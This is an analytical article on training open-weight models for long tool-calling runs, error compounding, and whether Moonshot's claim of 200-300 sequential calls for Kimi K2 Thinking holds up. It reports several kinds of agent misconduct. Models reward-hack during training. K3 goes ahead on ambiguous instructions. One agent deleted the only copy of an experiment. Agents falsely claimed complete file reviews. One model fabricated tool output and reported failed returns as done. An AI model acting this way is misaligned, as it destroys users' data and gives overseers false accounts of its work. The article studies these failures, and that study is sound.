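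Training with sub-agents makes credit assignment harder, because whether the final answer is right doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs. Moonshot updates only the main agent during this training and keeps the sub-agents fixed. The main agent earns the usual reward for the result and two temporary ones. The first is for starting sub-agents, because the model otherwise tends to do everything itself. But the model can collect that reward by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second is for sub-agents finishing their assignments. Moonshot gradually reduces both temporary rewards to zero.

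Moonshot also limits these runs by "critical steps", which count only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the main agent takes one step to start three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the run has 53 steps but only 31 critical ones. The critical count could be lowered by splitting the longest job into parallel parts, but not by adding a fourth short job.

K2.5 scored 78.4 on BrowseComp with sub-agents, 74.9 with Discard-all and 60.6 with neither. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts, sub-agents reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results compare ways of running the finished model, so they don't show how much each temporary reward contributed.

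### Fifty-one million sandboxes

Every training run that executes commands needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment that the model can damage without affecting anything else. Kuaishou's system runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

For K3, Moonshot and its partners built AgentENV, a system for running agents in sandboxes. Open Source For You reports that it is available under the MIT licence. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the host machine's operating-system kernel. Moonshot found that aggressive agents crashed or froze the kernel, so AgentENV gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel. According to codepointer, training and evaluation together used 51,219,741 sandboxes, created from about 1.5 million different starting images. That is an average of about 34 sandboxes per image.

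A sandbox sits idle for most of a run while the model generates the next call. If generation takes 98% of an hour-long run, the commands take only 72 seconds. AgentENV can save and pause a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Pausing after each of 300 steps would add less than a minute to the run. The same mechanism keeps unfinished runs intact between training rounds and restores them after a failure. It can also copy a finished sandbox so a verifier can run tests without changing the original.

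Smaller groups often rent sandboxes, which gets expensive at this scale. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes an open training system that runs sandboxes on the user's own machines instead. The system also records every run, because its developers kept finding network failures, bad behaviour and reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

Moonshot designed K3's rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat. When the task is to speed up GPU code, Moonshot penalises the model for reusing saved results or lowering the numerical precision. A web project scores zero if it doesn't build or if the model fakes the result. Such rules matter more in long runs, which give the model more time to find a shortcut.

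### What the developers tested

DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot describe their methods in much more detail than they test them. They report ablations, which remove or change one part and measure the difference, for only a few. Moonshot compared K2 Thinking before and after Toggle, and its earlier research agent with and without training under context management. DeepSeek showed that training on its synthetic tasks improves scores on unfamiliar tools. Its comparison with Speciale is weaker evidence because several things changed at once.

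Most of the other methods are supported only by the developers' own statements. DeepSeek says that masking stale failures helps "in certain training scenarios" but doesn't identify them. It shows no training runs without fixed routing or the corrected KL estimate. MiniMax's 2025 paper on an earlier model, M1, shows CISPO doing better than GRPO on the 2024 AIME, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* doesn't repeat the comparison for long runs with tools. It also doesn't report how the composite reward compares with a single final score, or any results for window sizes other than 0.3N. M2.7 scored 33.8 points higher than M2 on BrowseComp, but MiniMax also added new kinds of training data between the two models and attributes the largest gains to that data.

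The lack of ablations is understandable, since repeating a large training run to remove one component would be very expensive. The claims about stability are more credible than most, because a developer can see when training collapses. The claims about credit assignment need better evidence, because a model can improve steadily even with a poor method of assigning credit.

### Which pressures keep a run going

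An outcome reward by itself favours persistence. A failure scores the same after 5 steps as after 300, so a model that knows it hasn't found the answer loses nothing by continuing, even if its chance of success is only 2%. The developers' other choices push in various directions:

| Training choice | Likely effect on a run |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward with no cost per step | Continue while there is any chance of success |
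| GRPO's averaging over each attempt's tokens | Weaker discouragement of long failures |
| Training with context management | Continue past the point where the window fills |
| Length penalty or token budget | Write less, and perhaps take fewer steps |
| Speed reward | Finish sooner or make calls in parallel |
| Limit on critical steps | Divide the work among sub-agents |

These effects follow from the formulas, and the developers haven't measured most of them. In particular, a token budget doesn't have to reduce the number of tool calls in a run. A model could cut its reasoning from 300 to 200 tokens per step, saving 29% of its output, and still make all 200 calls. Despite DeepSeek's length penalty, V3.2 evidently kept checking its work until it ran out of context.

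The training tasks probably matter as much as the rewards. If most of them need long runs, the model rarely gets to practise stopping early or asking the user a question. Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations and attributes this to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in K3's training. When K3 runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous instruction, it may make a decision the user didn't expect and carry on. Moonshot advises developers who don't want this to set explicit limits in the system prompt.

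## What goes wrong over hundreds of steps

When K3 makes a decision the user didn't expect and carries on, every later step may depend on that decision. Later steps may also depend on any mistake the model makes, so the result of a long run depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes and how often it repairs them.

### If every mistake were fatal

In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step makes the whole run fail. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ, which falls to 50% after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

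| Success per step | Chance of completing 300 steps | Steps until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 22% | 138 |
| 99.77% | 50% | 301 |
| 99.9% | 74% | 693 |

Raising a model's single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a single-step test, but lets it run ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

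Real agents make mistakes more often than any row of the table assumes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by open and closed models, including some from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They worked from labels that mark each step of the coding and command-line runs as right or wrong. After a right step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time on SWE-bench and 5.3% on Terminal-Bench. At 3%, a 300-step run would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing no mistakes. Nearly every successful run of that length must therefore contain mistakes that the model later made up for. (This is an extrapolation, since the runs averaged only about 30 steps.)

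The formula also wrongly assumes that mistakes are independent. After a wrong step, the next step was wrong 40.4% of the time on SWE-bench and 58.1% of the time on Terminal-Bench.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Mistakes could cluster simply because some tasks are harder than others. To find out whether one mistake causes another, researchers have to insert mistakes into the history themselves, as Sinha and colleagues did.

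The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each five-letter word in it. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after those two turns is 7. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B with thinking off, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

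The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. One likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors will probably contain another.

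Thinking removed the effect of earlier mistakes in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing a pattern of wrong answers. But these models also couldn't reread their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. If that is why thinking helped, the result may not carry over to M2 or K2 Thinking, which reread their reasoning throughout a run. One reason for concern is that non-thinking models that wrote out their working still got worse when the history contained invented working along with the wrong answers.

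Adding numbers is also much simpler than using tools, because a model can ignore a wrong total but can't ignore the effects of deleting a file at step 20. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a published set of failed agent runs and estimated that it occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because they relied on reading descriptions of each failure.

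Thinking can also make a model slower to change its approach. In a case from *CCTU* (2026), Kimi K2.5 had to find the location of a clash. With thinking off, it tried the two countries named in the question in turn and got the answer, but with thinking on, it tried to infer other locations and failed.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time after making a first mistake. On SWE-bench they recovered in 72% of such runs, although they overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76%. On Terminal-Bench they usually noticed the mistake but recovered in only 19%. The researchers' explanation is that software projects have tests, which reveal a mistake and then confirm the repair, while many command-line tasks give no such feedback. When nothing visibly broke, agents caught their mistake only about one time in seven. The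 researchers acknowledge that the comparison is tentative because it rests on smaller samples than their other results.

A mistake that produces no error message is especially dangerous in a long run. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

Tools can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made tools time out, reject logins or return wrong data. Each call had up to a 40% chance of failing, with at most five of these random failures per run. The model could still solve the tasks by trying again or using another tool. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with the failures. BFCL tests function calling over several turns.

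| Model | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9 → 56.1 | 91.2 → 71.1 | 81.5 → 54.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5 → 29.8 | 89.5 → 68.4 | 77.5 → 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0 → 37.7 | 38.6 → 29.8 | 50.0 → 29.0 |

Most users would see a failure rate far below 40%, but a long run could still contain as many failures. At a 2% failure rate, a run of 300 calls would average six failures.

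Small models correct few of their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that 96% of Qwen3-8B's runs on τ²-bench contained at least one error. Across τ²-bench and BFCL combined, the model later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps.

Training on examples of error recovery can help. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after training on 8,577 such examples, solved 24.5% of the tasks in a computer-use test within three attempts, compared with 13.8% after training on successful runs of the same kinds of task. The test runs began with no error already in place, so recovery training also helps in ordinary runs.

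Longer training examples may help too. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), quadrupling the maximum example length raised the number of successful runs with a repaired error from 27 to 42. The number that avoided the error rose less, from 42 to 54. The comparison covers only 36 tasks, but it fits the idea that models learn persistence from long runs.

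A model that keeps its history needs good advice to escape an error in it, so starting again is sometimes better. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried several ways of rescuing 213 failed search runs by Kimi K2.6. Starting again from the question fixed about 20. Returning to the step where the run seemed to go wrong and telling the model to reconsider fixed about 12, while giving it specific instructions at that step, based on another model's diagnosis, fixed about 37. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with DeepSeek's finding that Discard-all works better than a summary.

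### Checking the same work again

A model can also run out of context by checking its work too often, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports happened to V3.2 on MCPMark. DeepSeek doesn't say how many runs this affected or how many of their steps were checks. To fill the 128K window within MCPMark's usual 100 steps, a run must average about 1,280 tokens per step. Long web pages could easily produce that average.

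It isn't clear why the extra checks lowered the score, because MCPMark grades only the final state, and a model that had finished the work could still pass after running out of context. Either V3.2 often checked one part of a task before doing the rest, or DeepSeek counted runs that exceeded the context limit as failures. V3.2 still scored 38.0 in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 24.4 for M2 and 20.4 for K2 Thinking. DeepSeek doesn't say whether those models also made extra checks.

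Checks are most useful when they bring in new information, as running a test does. Checking earlier reasoning with more reasoning is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but used up their context windows sooner. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

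Training a model to think seems to encourage this kind of checking. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without thinking. These responses were to ordinary questions, without long runs of tool calls.

### Repeating, asking and stopping

Training for long tasks may leave a model with other habits that are harder to see in a benchmark score, such as repeating calls. Wu and colleagues found that the original Kimi K2 often took more than 30 steps on MCPMark while its success rate fell, and they suspected it was getting stuck in loops.

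Reinforcement learning can make repetition much worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model without a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, training collapsed within 30 iterations and the repetition rate passed 80%. They also give no reward to a run with four or more identical calls. No one has published how often K2 Thinking, M2 or V3.2 repeats a call.

We also have no published figures for how often these three models, or K3, ask the user a question when they should. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' tests with ambiguous requests. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 71.0% of retail tasks with ordinary requests and 61.1% with ambiguous ones. GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3 dropped by 12 to 13 points. But on airline tasks, all three did slightly better with ambiguous requests. The scores don't show whether the models asked the user or guessed.

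An agent that guesses can destroy data. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The agent still completed its task, and the run counted as a success on the benchmark. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and 75% were irreversible. The researchers don't break these figures down by model.

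Benchmarks rarely reward a model for asking for clarification or for recognising that it can't continue. Chen and colleagues left impossible tasks out of their scored tests because existing graders give no credit for stopping correctly. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use on real servers, doesn't include conversations in which the model asks for clarification, which it leaves to future work.

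Models also stop too early. *MCP-Atlas* reports that stronger agents usually start gathering the right evidence but often stop just before they have all the evidence the task requires. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested models with unreliable tools and found that they kept calling tools without recovering in 48.6% of failed runs and gave up early in 26.7%. Kimi K2.6 stood out for using its tools too little, even though the Kimi family is known for long runs.

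### Unfinished work reported as done

The evidence on false reports of completion is much better. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, such as a payment service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set fitted in the model's context window. They used the record of tool calls to find out which files the agent had opened, and counted a file even if the agent had read only one distinctive line of it. Another model then compared the list of opened files with the agent's final report.

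Each row below covers 100 runs. The open-weight models all ran in Claude Code, and the closed ones in their own companies' harnesses.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted missing some | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
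| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash left files unopened, its report was misleading in 57 of 67 runs (85%). The figure is 65% for GLM-5.3, 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 95% for GPT-5.6-sol, so the problem isn't specific to open models. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

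Smyth and colleagues didn't test any Kimi or MiniMax model. Their results also can't show whether training on long tasks causes the habit, because they didn't test a version of the same model without that training. Such training is a plausible cause, since a verifier that accepts convincing reports would reward false claims along with true ones.

In a few cases, models go further and invent results. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return products to Amazon. Its tool calls ended in login and server errors. The model wrote fake tool output, including return numbers, and reported that the returns had gone through.

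### Does a long run show ability or inefficiency?

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. The figures in the table come from *ReCast* (2026) and *TensorBench* (2026), a test of programming in a compiler project.

| Source | Model | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReCast* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.7 steps | 21.6 steps |
| *ReCast* | Qwen3-235B | 18.5 steps | 24.0 steps |
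| *TensorBench* | Qwen3 | 123 calls | about 128 calls |
| *TensorBench* | Claude 4.7 | 69 calls | 69 calls |

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) reports lower pass rates on questions where the agent made more calls.

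These comparisons don't show that the extra steps caused the failures. A model usually stops once it has succeeded, and harder tasks take longer and fail more often. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks in 10 calls each and 30% of hard tasks in 100 calls each. Its longer runs fail more often, but limiting every run to 10 calls would only make it fail the hard tasks it now solves.

A better test changes only the round limit. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), raising it from 15 to 25 improved success rates, although no task needed more than 15 calls and the average was 5.4. So the extra rounds helped largely because the agents had used some of the earlier ones inefficiently.

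Liang and colleagues examined 1,243 failed search runs by eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and marked the step at which each run went decisively wrong. The models made 45.4% of their tool calls after that step, an average of 16.7 per run, without repairing the error.

Never finding the evidence accounted for 29% to 33% of failures in models that made few calls, but only 16% to 19% in models that made many. The models that made many calls more often failed by mishandling what they had found, for example by settling on the wrong candidate or ignoring one of the question's conditions. In a quarter of all the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. More calls therefore help models find evidence, but they don't fix mistakes in using it. The data include only failures, so they don't show how much the extra calls raised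 the success rate.

Making many tool calls is evidence of ability only if the calls contribute to a correct result. To show that they do in runs of 300 calls, a developer would need to report how often such runs succeed and how often the model solves the same tasks when limited to 100 calls.

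## What Kimi K2 Thinking's claim of 200 to 300 tool calls rests on

Moonshot has published neither of these figures for K2 Thinking. It has published the claim in several wordings, the limits it used in its tests, a set of scores, and one run with a stated number of calls.

### What the wordings mean

The claim comes from Kimi's launch post and Moonshot AI's model card, which phrase it differently.

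| Source | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post, introduction | "up to 200 – 300 sequential tool calls without human interference" | A maximum |
| Launch post, introduction | "reasoning coherently across hundreds of steps" | The quality of the reasoning |
| Launch post, part on search | The same range, without "up to" | Possibly a usual length |
| Model card | "stable tool-use across 200–300 sequential calls" | The reliability of the calls |
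| Model card | "surpassing prior models that degrade after 30–50 steps" | A comparison |

A maximum is the easiest of these to achieve. A simple harness continues while the model keeps calling tools, so one run of 300 calls would make the first wording true, even if the answer was wrong. It is also odd to give a maximum as a range, and Moonshot doesn't explain why it did. Perhaps the longest runs were nearer 200 calls on some tasks and nearer 300 on others.

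"Coherently" and "stable" are stronger claims, as is "without drift" in the model card, but Moonshot doesn't define any of these terms. They could mean that the calls are valid, that the model doesn't repeat itself, or that it keeps working on the user's question. A model could make 300 valid and varied searches about the wrong person, which would meet the first two definitions but not the third.

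None of the wordings includes a success rate, and readers can't calculate one from an overall score. The table shows two invented models that each attempt 1,000 search questions.

| Calls in the run | Runs | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 600 | 450 (75%) | 390 (65%) |
| 51 to 100 | 200 | 110 (55%) | 110 (55%) |
| 101 to 200 | 120 | 34 (28%) | 60 (50%) |
| 201 to 300 | 80 | 8 (10%) | 42 (53%) |
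| All | 1,000 | 602 | 602 |

Both models score 60.2%, which is K2 Thinking's score on BrowseComp. Both typically make 50 or fewer calls but can make "up to 300." Model A's longest runs nearly always fail, while model B's succeed about half the time. If the harness stopped every run at 100 calls and every run it cut short failed, A would still score 56.0% and B would drop to 50.0%. Everything Moonshot has published about K2 Thinking is compatible with either pattern.

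### The limits in Moonshot's tests

In its search tests, Moonshot allowed K2 Thinking at most 300 steps, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in each. On Humanity's Last Exam, it allowed at most 120 steps, with up to 48,000 tokens in each.

The claim's upper figure of 300 matches the step limit for the search tests, which suggests that the claim comes from those tests and that some runs reached or came close to 300 steps. Moonshot doesn't state this connection, and it may have chosen the limit because it already knew from training how long the model's runs could usefully get. None of the published limits matches the lower figure of 200.

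If the number does come from the limit, 300 is where the harness stopped the model, and K2 Thinking might have found more answers with 400 steps. But in most of the runs that reached 300, the model may already have stopped making progress. A run that hits the limit ends before the model chooses to answer, so it probably counts as a failure unless the harness then asks for a final answer. Moonshot doesn't say whether its harness did.

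A limit on steps can also allow more calls than steps, since one step can contain several parallel calls. Moonshot may, however, count each call as a step. For its later tests with sub-agents, *Kimi K2.5* defines the step limit as the total number of tool calls and other interactions with the environment, so 100 steps allow up to 100 calls. If the harness for K2 Thinking counted this way, its search limit was exactly 300 calls.

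The score on Humanity's Last Exam can't support the claim of 200 to 300 sequential tool calls because the model was limited to 120 steps on that test, though Moonshot presents the two together. Moonshot gives no step limit for its coding tests. Only the search tests could support the claim, and even in those the model couldn't always reread its evidence, because the harness hid earlier tool results once the context window was full.

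The system prompt can also affect how long a run lasts. Moonshot's notes on K2 Thinking's search tests don't include the system prompt, but *Kimi K2.5* includes the one used for the next model. That prompt describes the problem as very difficult and instructs the model to use tools, to search whenever it is uncertain, and to stay focused on the original question, which should reduce drift. If K2 Thinking had a similar prompt, some of its persistence came from the instructions, and a user who typed in only a question would probably see shorter runs.

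### What Moonshot showed

Moonshot states the length of only one K2 Thinking run, in which the model solved a PhD-level mathematics problem with 23 interleaved reasoning and tool calls. This is about a tenth of the claimed length. Moonshot says earlier models get worse at 30 to 50 steps, so by its account an earlier model could also have completed a run this long. The example shows that K2 Thinking can use tools while reasoning about a hard problem, but it isn't evidence about long runs.

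The search scores are more relevant. The table compares K2 Thinking with the non-thinking K2 0905, using scores from Moonshot AI's model card. BrowseComp-ZH is the Chinese version of BrowseComp, and FinSearchComp-T3 tests financial research.

| Benchmark, with tools | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 7.4 | 60.2 | +52.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 22.2 | 62.3 | +40.1 |
| FinSearchComp-T3 | 10.4 | 47.4 | +37.0 |
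| Seal-0 | 25.2 | 56.3 | +31.1 |
| Frames | 58.1 | 87.0 | +28.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.7 | 44.9 | +23.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.2 | 71.3 | +2.1 |

The gain is largest on BrowseComp, where persistence should help most. K2 Thinking's score there is more than twice the human baseline of 29.2% that Moonshot reports. A model that lost track of the question after a few dozen steps probably could not do this well, unless most of the questions need fewer steps than that.

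K2 Thinking could have improved on K2 0905's BrowseComp score without completing any successful run of 200 calls. For example, K2 0905 might have given up after five searches, while K2 Thinking found most of its answers within 40. Moonshot describes the model as an effort to scale both thinking tokens and tool-calling steps. The natural evidence for that would be BrowseComp scores at several step limits, such as 50, 100, 200 and 300, but Moonshot gives the score at only one limit.

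The scores don't measure coherence either. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the results by the official method for Humanity's Last Exam, which scores only the final answer. A run that wandered for 150 steps and then found the right answer would get full marks.

### The leaked answers on Hugging Face

Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face, where many developers publish models and datasets, during these tests. Without the block, K2 Thinking scored 51.3 on Humanity's Last Exam instead of 44.9. Kimi's launch post explains that access to the site may leak data from some benchmarks. A model with a search tool could find a copy of the exam and look up the answers.

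The 6.4-point difference probably shows roughly how much such copies can help. Some of the gain could be legitimate, since Hugging Face also has pages that would help with a question without giving away its answer. But answers may also have spread to websites that Moonshot didn't block, in which case 44.9 is still slightly too high.

Moonshot deserves credit for reporting both scores and using the lower one as its headline. Still, the gap between them makes the scores weaker evidence of long reasoning. A model that makes more calls visits more pages and has more chances to find a leaked answer, which would raise its score without any better reasoning. Only the record of a run could show whether the model worked out the answer or found it leaked.

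### Trying it at home

Ordinary users couldn't check the claim at launch because kimi.com offered only a chat mode with fewer tools, and the full agentic mode wasn't ready. The Decoder reported that the smaller set of tools made responses faster.

Developers had more options, because Moonshot released the weights and sold access to the model through its API. But they had to supply their own search engine, browser and harness, write their own prompt, and decide what to do when the context window filled up. A developer whose runs ended after 60 calls couldn't tell whether the model or the setup was responsible.

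### Evidence that Moonshot hasn't published

Neither the launch post nor the model card includes an average or a distribution of run lengths for K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI has published an average before, reporting in June 2025 that its research agent, Kimi-Researcher, averaged 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 URLs. A company can therefore describe the same agent with a number in the tens or in the hundreds, depending on whether it counts steps or URLs.

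Moonshot doesn't report success rates by number of calls either. It could have done so from its existing test logs, because the harness had to count steps to enforce the limit and the judge marked every answer. It also doesn't appear to have released the full record of any K2 Thinking run with 200 or more calls. Outsiders could use one such record to check whether the later calls built on the earlier ones, though it would prove little about reliability.

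Moonshot gives no source for its comparison with "prior models that degrade after 30–50 steps" and doesn't name the models, the tasks or the measure. The claim may be true of the original Kimi K2, whose runs on MCPMark were long and often unsuccessful, but it is doubtful as a claim about all earlier models. *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes runs with very many tool calls as already somewhat standard in closed models such as o3 and Grok 4. Lambert considers K2 Thinking one of the first *open* models with this ability, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

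"Degrade" also needs a definition, because a success rate that falls after 40 steps may only mean that the longer tasks are harder. To rule that out, Moonshot would have to compare models on the same tasks or measure the quality of individual steps early and late in a run.

Despite these omissions, the weakest version of the claim, that K2 Thinking can make 300 calls in a row, is quite believable, particularly as DeepSeek reported an average of 364 steps for V3.2 on BrowseComp with summaries. The stronger versions may also be true, but the only support for them is Moonshot's own statement.

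### What Moonshot has disclosed about the training

Moonshot doesn't seem to have written a technical report on K2 Thinking, which might have answered some of these questions. *Kimi K2* is about the original model, and its main results compare only non-thinking models, even in the February 2026 version, three months after K2 Thinking's release. *Kimi K2.5*, from the same month, cites the launch post when it refers to K2 Thinking.

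*Kimi K2.5* reports that K2 Thinking averaged 30,000 output tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, 37,000 on IMO-AnswerBench and 29,000 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek's figure for the AIME was lower, about 24,000. All of these tests were run without tools, and Moonshot did not publish how many calls K2 Thinking makes when it has them.

The model card describes K2 Thinking as trained end to end to interleave reasoning with function calls, which implies that Moonshot trained the two together instead of adding tool use to a finished reasoning model. Moonshot doesn't describe the training tasks, the rewards or how many steps each training run contained. The claim of 200 to 300 tool calls would be easier to believe if the model was regularly trained on runs of 200 steps rather than 30.

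Moonshot's staff answered questions on Reddit after the release, and the company later published a selection of the answers as *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*. Asked what the hardest part of making K2 Thinking was, the team names alternating between thinking and tool use as one challenge and says it "takes a lot of work to get right". In another answer, the team says the training favours relatively more thinking tokens to get the best results. None of the six published answers discusses the length of runs or how often they succeed.

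Lambert doesn't consider making many calls a major technical achievement, because he thinks it emerges naturally during reinforcement learning, especially on tasks where the model has to search for the answer. His account and Moonshot's can both be right. Rewarding correct answers may be enough to make a model search more, but getting it to use its reasoning well between calls, in many harnesses, could still take a lot of work. Neither Lambert nor Moonshot gives data on how the number of calls changed during K2 Thinking's training.

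### How the figure spread

Many sources quickly repeated the claim, which can make it look better supported than it is. On the day of the release, Willison quoted the model card's sentence about stable tool use. Pandaily, which covers Chinese technology, also attributed the claim to Kimi but dropped the lower figure, writing "up to 300 tool-call cycles in a single session".

The cloud catalogues are less careful about attribution. Google Cloud's catalogue states as fact that the model can make up to 200 to 300 sequential calls without human intervention. NVIDIA's catalogue repeats this range and the comparison with earlier models that degrade after 30 to 50 steps. Its description follows Moonshot's so closely that it keeps the phrase "we built it as a thinking agent", although NVIDIA didn't build the model.

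None of these pages presents a test of the claim, and every page that repeats the figure relies on the same source. Interconnects also quotes it, and Lambert adds that he hopes to find time to try the model thoroughly.

### Larger numbers for later models

Moonshot has used much larger numbers since then, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Model | Moonshot's figure | How the work was organised |
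|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 200 to 300 calls | One sequence |
| K2.5, January 2026 | Up to 1,500 calls | Up to 100 sub-agents in parallel |
| K2.6, April 2026 | More than 4,000 calls | One coding project, over 12 hours |
| K2.6, April 2026 | More than 1,000 calls | Another coding project, 13 hours |
| K2.6, April 2026 | 4,000 steps | Up to 300 sub-agents in parallel |
| K3, July 2026 | More than 3,900 searches, fetches and data pulls | One research project, organisation not stated |

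The figure of 1,500 tool calls for K2.5 is a total across sub-agents. If 100 sub-agents share the calls equally, each makes only 15, fewer than K2 Thinking made in the mathematics example. Moonshot is also inconsistent about whether 1,500 is a maximum. The announcement of *Kimi K2.5* gives it as one, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives "over 1,500 tool calls".

A long sequence of calls is much harder to complete than the same number in parallel. In the simple model where every mistake is fatal and each call succeeds 99% of the time, a sub-agent completes 15 calls 86% of the time, but one agent would complete 1,500 calls in a row only about once in 3.5 million attempts. A sub-agent can also fail without ruining the whole job, because the main agent can reassign the work. So the rise from 300 to 1,500 calls doesn't mean K2.5 could follow a line of reasoning five times as long.

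Moonshot's published limits for K2.5 fit this reading. On BrowseComp with sub-agents, the main agent could take at most 15 steps and each sub-agent at most 100. In Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs, the limits were 100 steps for the main agent and 50 for each sub-agent. No agent in these tests could take more than 100 steps, while K2 Thinking could take up to 300 in its search tests.

K2.6 has two separate figures of about 4,000. One is the total number of steps taken by its sub-agents, around 13 each. The other is the number of tool calls in a single project, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, in which K2.6 set up a small Qwen model on a Mac and wrote software in Zig, a little-used programming language, to run it. Over 14 rounds of changes, it raised the speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens a second, roughly 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular program for running models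 locally. In the project with more than 1,000 calls, K2.6 tried 12 ways of speeding up an open-source financial trading engine, changed over 4,000 lines of code and nearly tripled the engine's throughput in one measurement.

These two examples are better evidence than anything Moonshot offered for K2 Thinking, because each includes both the number of calls and a measurable result. A model that had lost track of its goal would be unlikely to make a program almost 13 times as fast. Coding suits long runs, since the model can measure the speed after each change and undo changes that don't help. But Moonshot chose both examples and doesn't say how many similar projects failed.

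They also can't be unbroken lines of reasoning. K2.6's context window holds 262,144 tokens, or about 65 per call over 4,000 calls, which is hardly enough for the calls themselves. The harness must have shortened or restarted the history many times, and Moonshot doesn't describe how. The project went through 14 rounds of changes, averaging nearly 300 calls each, so it may have been closer to a series of runs as long as K2 Thinking's longest than to one run of 4,000 calls.

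Moonshot AI describes a project in which K3 researched 42 years of the AI chip industry, using more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and more than 1,100 data pulls from a terminal over at least 120 rounds of improvement, or roughly 30 calls per round. Moonshot doesn't say whether one agent did all of this in sequence, and another of its K3 examples used more than 20 sub-agents at once. It also describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip and checked it in simulation, but doesn't give the number of calls.

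## What outside testers measured

A direct test of long runs would record, for every attempt, how many calls the model made, whether it was still working on the user's request, and whether it succeeded. To check that the model was still following the request, the tester could give it a rule at the start that matters only much later. In the shop example, the user might begin by telling the model not to change January's sales, and the tester would look at those sales after call 250. The tester would then report separate success rates for runs of up to 50 calls, 51 to 100, and so on up to 300, and note each time the harness deleted part of the history.

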